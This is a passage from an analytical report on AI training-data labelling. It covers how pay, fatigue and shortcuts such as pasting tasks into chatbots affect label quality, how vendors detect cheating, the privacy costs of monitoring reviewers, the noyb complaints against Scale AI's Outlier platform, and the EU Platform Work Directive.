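Higher pay could improve labels by making the same people try harder or by attracting people who are better at the work. Most experiments have tested the first effect, and their results conflict. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a paper on a tool for designing online tasks, lists studies in which quality rose with pay, one in which it rose and then fell, and several in which it stayed the same.

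In 2009 Mason and Watts found that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform, did more tasks when each task paid more, but the quality of their work didn't improve. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so the higher rate apparently didn't motivate them to do better work. This makes sense when the price per task is fixed, because the quickest way to earn more is to do each task just well enough and move on.

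By contrast, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports that higher base pay produced better work in a proofreading task and a spot-the-difference picture game. The researchers suggest that workers thought careful work was more likely to be accepted, so a higher rate gave them more to lose. Perhaps pay improves quality mainly when workers expect someone to check the result. That would fit both findings, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

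*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed MTurk workers, who said that higher pay and bonuses both made them put in more effort. On average, they wanted at least $13.72 an hour. But one worker warned that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

Laux and colleagues offered half their participants a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it, a much smaller difference than between participants given precise rules and those given a general standard. The bonus made a statistically clear difference only among people who had the precise rules. Extra effort probably helps less when labelers don't know what the client wants.

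That result shows little about what would happen if a vendor raised a low hourly wage, because the bonus depended on accuracy and the basic pay was already generous, at £4.50 for a task that took less than five minutes on average.

Reviewers may also work less carefully if they think nobody will use their labels. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) describes an experiment in which 2,471 workers in the United States and India marked points on images. Workers who were told the task had a worthwhile purpose labelled more images, but the quality of their labels was not significantly better. Those who were told their labels would be thrown away produced lower-quality labels, though they labelled no fewer images. A vendor could cheaply avoid this drop in quality by telling reviewers in general terms how the client uses their labels.

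Pay could also improve accuracy by changing who does the work, which these experiments mostly don't test. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys. Clients pay that rate for legal knowledge, which a generalist who lacks it can't supply by concentrating harder for a bonus.

Pay may also affect how long people stay. Respondents to the union's survey had been with their employer for a median of one year. If low pay drives people out just as they become good at the job, accuracy will suffer in a way that an experiment lasting a few minutes can't detect. Raising a $14 wage could therefore improve accuracy even if it doesn't immediately make people more careful, but researchers have much better evidence for the benefits of clear instructions.

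### Fatigue and distress

Exhausted or distressed reviewers very likely make more mistakes. Ephantus Kanyugi, the Kenyan annotator who outlined wounds in crime-scene images, told AFP that some people in the trade work 20 hours a day, Dawn reported. Anyone working those hours will make mistakes, but it is harder to say how many, or whether the labels also become biased.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and postpone any advice. For illustration, they suppose that 20% of ratings come from people in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. An even split between two answers would then become 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting one. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the effect, because the share of strained raters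 would stay the same.

They don't show that distressed raters have made any real model worse, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference rating is limited. Surveys found high distress among content moderators, but that doesn't establish that their decisions get worse. A chatbot's comforting tone could also have a simpler explanation, such as a company's decision to make it warm. The idea is still plausible enough to test.

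Companies could test much of this with records they probably already have. For example, they could compare each rater's accuracy on test items in the first and last hours of a shift. To test the effect of distress, they could give raters who already do both kinds of work a violent batch and a harmless one in random order, with similar test items after each. On some of those items, the comforting answer would have to be the worse one, or the test would miss the bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict.

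## Shortcuts, AI-written labels and problems that go unreported

An honest label reports what the reviewer judged after doing the task, even if that judgement is wrong. A tired rater who misreads an answer about drug doses and scores it too high has made a mistake, but her label is honest. A rater who clicks on one of two answers without reading either will pick the better one about half the time, and one who pastes in a chatbot's verdict may do better. Both are still being dishonest, because the client paid for a judgement that the rater never made.

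Clearer instructions and more time help people who are trying to do the task, but are much less effective with people who have decided not to do it.

### What a shortcut is worth

Suppose a task pays $5 and takes 30 minutes done properly, or 6 minutes if the reviewer pastes it into a chatbot. Honest work then earns $10 an hour, and the shortcut saves 24 minutes, worth $4 at that rate. Say the vendor catches 2% of shortcuts and closes the account of anyone it catches. A reviewer who cares only about money will work honestly only if

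0.02 × cost of losing the account > $4

so losing the account has to cost her more than $200. The threshold stays about the same if she fills the saved time with more shortcuts. Five of them in half an hour earn her an extra $20, but they also give the vendor five chances to catch her.

A loss of $200 equals 20 hours' pay for honest work. Someone with steady work and no alternative has far more than that to lose, while someone who works 20 hours a week and could find an equally good project within a few days has less. Many people would do the task properly even if nobody checked, but the vendor is relying on their conscience when they have less than $200 to lose.

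#### When accounts are for sale

The threat of losing an account is weaker if the reviewer can buy another. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on labelling platforms. One seller asked $70 for an Outlier account, took the money, then demanded more and never handed over the account. Another offered access to an Indian account for $25.

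If $70 reliably bought a working account, each shortcut would carry an expected penalty of only $1.40, and the vendor would have to catch nearly 6% of shortcuts to deter them. If an account cost $25, the vendor would have to catch 16%. But if only one purchase in three is genuine, a working account costs $210 on average and the shortcut no longer pays, so fraud by account sellers may help the platforms by deterring shortcuts.

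Some account holders in rich countries let a worker elsewhere do the tasks and split the pay. A Kenyan worker told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. A worker in this position may lose less than the owner if Outlier closes the account, but he still has some reason to be careful. The Kenyan worker blamed suspensions on people who submit poor work.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Outlier seems to catch some of this trade, since one organiser complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts.

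#### When work is scarce

A shortage of tasks can discourage shortcuts or encourage them. A reviewer who doesn't expect more work after a project ends has little to lose by taking shortcuts in its last days. Where reviewers compete for a limited supply of tasks, one who takes shortcuts also gets the next task before an honest colleague. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 26% of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks.

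But saved time is worth less if there is no paid work to fill it. If she values her free time at $2 an hour, the time the shortcut saves is worth 80 cents to her, and the threshold falls to $40. A reviewer with no other income may also lose much more than $200 if she loses her account.

### Reviewers who paste in AI output

The best-known estimate of how many crowdworkers use AI is now more than three years old. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a text classifier. They cautioned that the result might not apply to tasks less suited to a chatbot.

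Xu and Malkin (2026) provide a better recent measurement in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, and recorded copying, pasting and typing. They flagged people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

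The gap between the platforms is too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of those accounts may have belonged to the same few people. The 8% is much less precise because it is four people out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that anyone they flagged had used AI.

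*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports other estimates, which differ depending on whether they rely on classifiers, behaviour or participants' own admissions. Researchers who look for AI-written answers by eye may miss many. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may be better at spotting such answers or may have run more studies.

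All these figures come from crowdworkers and survey participants, who have less to lose than most raters. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for five minutes, while a contractor on OpenAI's Project Lily, described earlier, could lose a job paying more than $50 an hour. The figures show that AI use can become very common where pay is low and accounts are easy to get, but they don't measure how much of the data behind today's chatbots is AI-written.

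The motive for using AI is also unclear. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they wanted to save effort rather than time. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else was on Prolific, so the comparison is partly between two platforms.

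#### Contractors on OpenAI's projects

The clearest evidence about raters comes from *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Cox spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the surest way to get dismissed. Another admitted using it, saying "I just needed a little boost," and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

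Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Enforcement may be less consistent elsewhere. A forum post by Infrapink quotes a New Scientist report about a former Outlier worker who said he had used AI for his tasks. He said he was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same, and that management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning". Another worker said that only the "sloppiest" users get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs.

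These are a few people's accounts, and workers who have been dismissed or who cheat successfully may overestimate how many others cheat. But Mercor, in its statement, and OpenAI, in its instructions to its checkers, both treat AI use as a real problem.

#### Why a good AI label can still do harm

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) acknowledges that labels made with AI are sometimes more accurate than people's. If the task is to find the dates in a contract, the client may lose only the money it could have saved by using a model directly. The paper is more concerned with tasks such as judging which answer people prefer or whether a comment is toxic, where the client wants to know what people think. AI-written labels on these tasks also defeat the purpose of using people to check a model.

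The drone survey shows how AI-written answers could distort findings about people's opinions. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 29.6% of the people not suspected of using AI answered that it should be deleted, compared with 11.1% of those suspected. The suspected AI answers were also longer and more alike. The difference between the platforms could explain part of this, but a company that relied on the AI answers might underestimate how much people care about deletion.

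Some raters go further and sabotage the work. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Deliberately picking the worse of two answers does exactly twice as much damage as choosing at random. If 80% of honest raters prefer an answer and 5% of all raters choose at random, the answer's share of the votes falls to 78.5%. If that 5% always choose the answer they think is worse, it falls to 77%. The contractor doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating, which is probably right for one person with one account but less so for someone who controls 40 accounts.

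### Spam and false credentials on a Google project

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine described a flood of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents defined spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI-written text.

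Former workers said many contributors lacked the degrees the work required and that nobody checked. One, who had managed a task queue, recalled the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on them. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some that the company banned came back by hiding their location.

A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards could be true even if the former workers are right, because they mostly described the work submitted to Scale, not the data it delivered. The documents don't show how much bad data reached Google. The safeguards would probably catch gibberish more reliably than a fluent but mistaken chemistry answer from someone who had invented a degree, since whoever checks that answer has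 to know the chemistry.

Scale AI also tried to keep out contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This is a crude remedy because it excludes honest workers along with spammers and gives the honest ones a reason to lie about where they live. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) describes freelancers on general job platforms who lied about their location to get past discrimination. One opened his account with a phone number and bank details provided by a friend in the United States.

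A false location doesn't always make the labels worse. A man in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch that he had solved math problems through an Italian account, and his work may have been excellent. But if the client had wanted to know what Italians find offensive, even his honest opinions would have misled it. If the account gives access to users' chats, the client also no longer knows who is reading them.

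### Problems that nobody reports

An accurate label can leave out the most important thing the reviewer saw. Suppose an annotator draws a box around a bed in footage from camera glasses and correctly labels it "bed". She also notices that the woman undressing beside it seems unaware of the camera, but the form has no place to report this, so the client receives the label without a warning.

This silence also misleads the client, although the reviewer hasn't lied. A client that receives no reports may conclude that there are no problems, when it has only made them hard to report. If one reviewer in 20 reports what she sees, five reports a month could mean 100 cases.

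Sama's annotators had no way to flag such footage. Confidentiality agreements also discouraged them from discussing it publicly, The Next Web reported, and mass redundancies followed after some did. Two people who had worked for Outlier, another vendor, told The Tynan Files, a journalist's newsletter, that their contracts forbade them to tell anyone anything about their work.

Fear of losing her account can stop a reviewer from reporting a problem, even if the risk is small. Suppose a report takes six unpaid minutes, worth $1, and she believes there is a 1% chance that reporting will make her lose an account she values at $2,000. Reporting then has an expected cost of $21, and she gets nothing for it. A more valuable account makes her less tempted to take shortcuts but also more hesitant to complain. A vendor that relies on the threat of dismissal may therefore get more careful labels and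 fewer reports of problems.

#### The companies' reasons for secrecy

The best reason for confidentiality is the privacy of the people in the data, such as the woman in the leaked Roomba images. Clients also have commercial reasons, since a competitor can learn from a guide for raters what a company is about to release.

Secrecy also protects quality checks. Cox reported that contractors who check other people's work for OpenAI are told not to explain why they suspect AI, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". This is sensible, but it leaves an honest worker under suspicion with no specific accusation to answer. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) described exposed documents that marked some workers as cheating and others as banned by mistake.

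None of these reasons requires complete silence. An agreement can ban reviewers from copying a user's chat or naming an unreleased product and still let them tell a regulator that they regularly see people who don't know they are on camera. The Communications Workers of America also want reviewers to be able to organise and bargain without fear of breaching their agreements, and reviewers can do both without disclosing a user's data.

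A company could reply that reviewers should raise problems internally, and that even a general description may hurt its sales. Internal reports are often better for the user, because the company can delete a clip without anyone else learning about it. But they work only if someone acts on them, and the Alexa reviewers who heard an apparent sexual assault said Amazon declined to. The risk that customers will buy less once they know how a product works is a poor reason to keep that information from them.

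### Which remedies are worth the cost

The table gives rough, illustrative costs for 1,000 of the $5 tasks described above, which would cost $5,000 without any checks. The amounts don't include the cost of setting up each system.

| Remedy | Assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | 50 added | $250 |
| Duplicate labels | A second reviewer for one task in ten | $500 |
| Payment by the hour | Reviewers work 10% more slowly | $500 |
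| Protected reporting | Ten reports, each taking half an hour at $30 an hour | $150 |

#### Hidden test questions

If 5% of tasks are tests with known answers and someone taking shortcuts fails 40% of them, about 2% of shortcuts produce a failed test, which matches the detection rate in the earlier example. Doubling the number of tests would double that rate and cut the threshold from $200 to $100. But honest reviewers fail tests too, so a fair vendor would wait for several failures before closing an account, which makes the deterrent weaker than calculated here.

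The method suits factual tasks best. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that people's preferences differ, which makes it hard to tell a careless rater from one with unusual tastes. It proposes using a reward model to help select the test questions. This could work, but if the selection favours answers the model already scores highly, the test may also penalise raters who noticed something the model missed.

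Test questions also need to be ones that a chatbot answers wrongly or in a recognisable way. Xu and Malkin asked people the shape of a red ball. About 80% of the suspected AI answers called it a sphere or spherical, while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". This clue will stop working once people know about it.

#### Duplicate and repeated labels

Having two reviewers label the same item can expose those who click at random, because their answers will often disagree. But reviewers who paste the same question into the same chatbot will probably agree, and a vendor that rewards agreement would pay them for it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* proposes that the client also have models label the items, then give reviewers credit only for information that the models' labels don't already contain. The researchers tested the assumptions behind this method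 on two sets of subjective labels and five common models, which is promising but isn't a trial with paid raters.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing raters' preferences with an expert's works poorly because honest people disagree, and that asking raters the same question twice to see if their answers match can work better. Suppose a careful rater repeats her choice 85% of the time and a random clicker 50%. If raters needed at least 14 matches on 20 repeated questions to pass, about 2% of careful raters would fail and 6% of random clickers would pass. The 20 repeats would cost $100 per rater. But someone who always picks the longer answer would pass easily, as would many people who use a chatbot.

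#### Detecting or blocking AI

People who often use chatbots are good at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five such people judged whether 300 articles were AI-written, and their majority vote was almost always right. Only one automatic detector did as well. This partly supports OpenAI's instruction that checkers should judge the overall pattern themselves and not use detection tools. However, a two-line comment on an answer contains far fewer clues than an article, and a score with no comment contains none.

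Blocking copy and paste is easy but can make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, AI use dropped, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) had also found that such restrictions reduced AI use without ending it. Asking people not to use AI may be worth trying first. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked were flagged, compared with four of 50 who weren't asked, though that difference could be chance.

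AI agents that complete whole tasks on their own could make blocking even harder. Xu and Malkin found that agents from large companies often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. But *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns about agents that anyone can obtain and run.

#### Payment by the hour

Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing, because a reviewer who finishes in 6 minutes earns only $1. She can still use a chatbot and report 30 minutes, so the vendor has to trust her reported hours or monitor her screen. Mercor pays by the hour and still removes people for using AI, so hourly pay alone doesn't solve the problem. It also can't help much with boredom, and the contractor who wanted "a little boost" said they "felt no joy in the work".

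The stronger argument for hourly pay is that honest reviewers no longer lose money by being careful. A client could combine it with a modest number of hidden tests, which would probably cost less than having every item labeled more than once.

#### Protected reporting

An annotator who has noticed the woman beside the bed needs a button that removes the clip from the queue, pay for the time spent reporting it, and a promise that reporting won't count against them. Test questions and hourly pay don't help with this. The report should go to someone at the client as well as the vendor, because a vendor that fears losing the contract has a reason to withhold bad news.

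Protected reporting looks inexpensive, but the evidence for it comes mainly from cases where it was missing, and no trial shows how many more problems reviewers would report if they had it. Some reviewers would also use the report button to avoid tedious work. A client could measure both effects by planting staged clips, made with consenting actors, and counting how many reviewers report the clips they should and how many report harmless ones.

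## Monitoring of reviewers and leaks of their own data

Vendors collect a good deal of data about reviewers to catch cheating. A freelancer who rates strangers' chats may have to send the vendor a copy of her passport and a video of her face, then let it take screenshots while she works. If the vendor misuses or loses that data, she can suffer some of the same harms as users whose chats are mishandled.

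### What platforms collect, and the fraud it targets

| Data | Fraud it can reveal | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Invented people, or one person with several accounts | Borrowing a real person's document |
| Face photo or video, repeated over time | An owner who has sold or lent the account | The owner passes the check, then hands over the work |
| Location, from the internet address | Workers outside the country the client asked for | Software that disguises the address |
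| Screenshots | Pasting tasks into a chatbot, or charging for idle time | Using the chatbot on a phone |
| Keystrokes and mouse movements | Automated programs, pasted answers, long absences | Retyping a chatbot's answer by hand |

The trade in accounts that AlgorithmWatch investigated helps explain why vendors check faces more than once. When a Kenyan worker does tasks through a Canadian's account, the owner's real passport would pass any check at sign-up. A face check during a project could reveal the swap, unless the owner is available to take it.

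Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reviewed the policies of Outlier, Scale AI's freelance platform. Under these policies, Scale may collect identity documents, selfies, facial measurements, activity records and device identifiers. It uses an outside company, Persona, to verify identities, and may keep that data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. Scale may also share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, which has no obvious connection to fraud prevention.

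Some Outlier projects also require screen monitoring. According to a notice dated August 2026, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale says it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days and video after 90, with exceptions such as investigations. It also says the tool can't use the webcam or microphone, or record keystrokes that don't appear on the screen.

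A contributor who works 30 monitored hours a week would generate about 1,800 screenshots. Scale acknowledges that these can include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties, so one could capture a message from her doctor. If she is rating real conversations, the screenshots may also contain those. The monitoring would then create extra copies of a user's private chat, even though Scale monitors partly to keep clients' material confidential.

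Software checks the pictures, and Scale can suspend an account or withhold pay based on what it detects, in severe cases after a single picture. Even a very accurate detector would make mistakes at this volume. If it wrongly flagged one picture in 100,000, and its mistakes were independent, someone who worked 50 such weeks in a year would have about a 59% chance of at least one false accusation. That error rate is invented, but the example shows why a person should look at the picture before anyone loses an account.

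### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers to undergo an invasive biometric check to earn money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint was filed on behalf of one Outlier worker.

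#### Trackers

A tracker is a piece of code on a web page that reports what a visitor does, often to another company. noyb alleges that trackers linked to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and to the analytics services Sprig and Datadog, ran while people worked on Outlier and sent out their internet addresses, identifiers and details of the pages they had open.

Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises a report by Reuters, which saw the complaints. They describe up to 19 trackers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found they could turn the resulting file into a video replaying a whole work session.

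Rijo quotes Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, who asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Facebook's owner, Meta, also owns 49% of Scale and buys training data from it, so Meta could learn something about the people who train its models from a Facebook tracker on Outlier. The ownership link isn't evidence that Meta has used the data to follow individual workers.

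The technical evidence of what data left the workers' browsers is strong, but it is weaker on whether sending that data was illegal. EU law generally requires consent for trackers that a website doesn't strictly need, and a record of internet traffic can't by itself prove that a worker hadn't agreed. *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an analysis written by ChatGPT that makes this point and adds that Outlier's current cookie policy offers users a choice. Regulators can settle whether workers consented by asking Scale for its consent records.

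#### Face checks and unanswered requests

The complaints also object that workers had to send identity documents and facial video to Persona, and that the checks were repetitive and unexplained. The GDPR treats facial data as sensitive when a company uses it to identify someone, so Scale can't rely on legitimate interests to process it. Scale would probably need explicit consent, which is hard to give freely if refusing means losing the work. An alternative, such as a short video call with staff, would give workers more of a choice.

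According to Popular AI, noyb's third grievance is that four contributors asked for copies of their data and received no answer. People have a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. A regulator can check this grievance from dated messages without deciding difficult questions about trackers or consent. Workers could learn from the answers whether software had been deciding who got tasks.

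#### Scale's reply

Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October. According to Popular AI, it told Reuters that its checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure accurate payment. It said contributors turn on the screen recorder themselves, and that the company neither sells their personal data nor uses it to train customers' models. Scale also told The Register that its practices are disclosed and require contributors' consent, according to Rijo.

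These are reasonable purposes for identity checks and screenshots, but none of them explains why a work platform would need a TikTok tracker. Scale's appeal to consent also fits poorly with its screen-monitoring notice, where the company says it relies on legitimate interests for the monitoring and treats the click that starts screen sharing as technical permission only. Contributors who refuse monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

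No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Because Scale has no main office in the EU, each regulator can handle its own case, and they could reach different conclusions. But if Scale set up a European headquarters before the regulators finished, it could try the argument that defeated Italy's fine against OpenAI.

### The French report behind the complaints

Much of the evidence comes from *Surveillance at scale*, a report published on 15 October 2026 by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis to support workers' claims. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes the report's findings for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia. The researchers interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe and identified 16 programs that Outlier used to monitor them. They also recorded the browser traffic of 11 workers and studied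 94 instruction manuals, according to the analysis that Hetzscholdt published.

Most of those interviewed had university degrees and lived in countries with a high cost of living. They made about €1,200 a month on average, roughly 30% less than they needed to live on. Outlier released tasks in batches, and workers competed to click on them first and weren't paid while they waited for the next batch. A typical task had a limit of around 20 minutes, and anyone who went over it got half the pay.

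The researchers concluded that an automated system assigns the work using data on workers' performance and behavior on the platform. If so, monitoring affects honest workers as well as cheats, since a slow week could mean fewer tasks. A former worker, speaking under the pseudonym Clara, told IrpiMedia that she rushed from task to task because otherwise "gli altri mi fregavano il lavoro" (the others would steal her work).

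Carrer's report that workers' data went to AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI needs more caution. Persona names both among the companies it may use to extract and analyse data, but as Hetzscholdt's analysis points out, it also says that not all of them apply to every service. The list alone doesn't show that any Outlier worker's passport reached either company.

The researchers planned from the start to bring legal cases. In the conference abstract *AI Workers' rights litigation*, written while the technical analysis was still under way, Le Bonniec and Casilli described lawsuits as the project's final step. They also hoped to hold the AI companies that buy the data responsible for how vendors collect it. Le Bonniec had reviewed Siri recordings for an Apple contractor before going public about the work.

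A team looking for violations may give less attention to lawful practices, and 35 interviews can't show how common any experience is among 900,000 registered workers. But the traffic records are much less open to interpretation than the interviews, and Scale can check them against its own systems.

### When reviewers' data leaks

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. These included the documents mentioned earlier that marked some workers as cheats. Others contained contractors' names, private email addresses and pay disputes, and one listed nearly 1,000 people whom Scale had banned by mistake. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing such documents publicly.

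There was no sign that criminals had used the files. Still, a label such as "cheating" can hurt someone who applies to another vendor, particularly if the label is wrong and she never learns of it. The files also exposed clients, because they included confidential instructions for projects at Google, Meta and xAI.

The breach at Mercor in 2026 was more serious because outsiders attacked the company's systems. Mercor confirmed it at the end of March and traced it to malicious code that attackers had inserted into LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken several terabytes of data, including identity documents and video interviews. It released samples that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI interviewer. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action said the breach affected more than 40,000 people.

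Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they hold, and the figure in the lawsuit is an allegation. But if the group did take passports along with recordings of their owners' faces and voices, the victims can't fix the problem by changing a password. The files could also help someone get past identity checks and open accounts in the victims' names.

Some reviewers also lost work. Wired reported that Meta paused its projects with Mercor after the breach, so contractors on those projects could not log hours.

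How much a breach exposes depends heavily on how long the vendor keeps its files. If a platform has 10,000 active contributors who each stay for three months and are then replaced, and it keeps identity documents for two years after they leave, it will hold documents from about 90,000 people at any time. Deleting the documents one month after contributors leave would reduce that to about 13,000. Tax or employment law may require the vendor to keep some records longer, but it rarely requires keeping a video of someone's face.

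### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work done in the EU, wherever they are based, so it very probably covers Outlier.

If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law and court decisions determine what counts as control. Clara could point to the time limit, the halved pay and the software that handed out tasks. Scale could reply that she chose her own hours and could work for its competitors. The directive makes her case easier to bring but doesn't determine the outcome.

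The directive's limits on data protect genuine freelancers as well as employees. A platform's automated systems may not process private conversations or collect data when someone is neither working nor offering to work. A screenshot that captures a message to a friend could therefore break this rule, even if the worker started the recorder herself. The directive also prohibits identifying a worker by searching for her face in a database, but it still allows ordinary identity checks that compare her face with a photo she supplied earlier.

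Another prohibition covers data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. It prevents a platform from inferring a worker's mood from how she types and giving her less work because of it. It would probably also prevent a vendor from using software to detect that violent material had distressed a reviewer, even if the aim was to offer her a break. The vendor could still let her ask for a break, or provide a counsellor.

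Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and affect their work. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account, and workers can get a written explanation and ask for a review. Outlier would appear to break these rules if it suspended a worker in the EU because software flagged one screenshot and nobody checked it.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A reviewer in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. Her GDPR rights, such as access to her data, don't depend on the deadline.

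### Which checks could be less intrusive

The GDPR allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. Spain's regulator fined a company that made its drivers install work apps on their own phones, because the apps collected more data than the job required, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026). Most freelance reviewers also work on their own devices, so their situation is fairly similar.

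Advertising trackers are the easiest form of monitoring to give up, because a vendor can remove them from its work pages without reducing label quality. It could still advertise for recruits elsewhere.

Identity checks can protect accuracy when the client wants opinions from people in a particular country, and they matter for privacy when reviewers see real users' data. But they don't show whether someone is competent. On Scale's project for Google, former workers said contributors lacked the degrees they were supposed to have. Calling the university or giving a supervised test in the subject might have revealed this, but checking passports would not have.

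Repeated face checks do address account sharing, which a test at sign-up can't. A vendor could limit them to higher-risk events, such as a login from a new device or a change to the bank account that receives a reviewer's pay. It could also keep only the result of each check and delete the video, so that a breach would expose much less data.

Screenshots are harder to judge. They can catch a reviewer pasting tasks into a chatbot, but the vendor could get much of the same evidence without seeing her other tabs, by recording only paste events and typing speed in the answer box. Neither method catches a reviewer who photographs the task with her phone, but hidden test questions check the answer itself, whichever device she used.

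The best argument for close monitoring is that it protects users. Annotators leaked the intimate Roomba images, and a record of who opened or copied each file could help deter such leaks or identify the person responsible. But the record needs to cover only the private material. A client could keep that material on a locked remote desktop that blocks copying and logs each file a reviewer opens, without monitoring the rest of her computer. This costs more than a screen recorder and still can't stop her from photographing the screen with a phone, so it makes most sense for private chats and footage from people's homes.

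For ordinary rating work, vendors could test whether screenshots improve the labels. They could randomly assign reviewers to either full screen monitoring or recording of the answer box only, give both groups the same hidden questions, and compare their scores and the number of confirmed cheats. If the results were about the same, it would be hard to justify taking 1,800 screenshots of a reviewer's screen each week.
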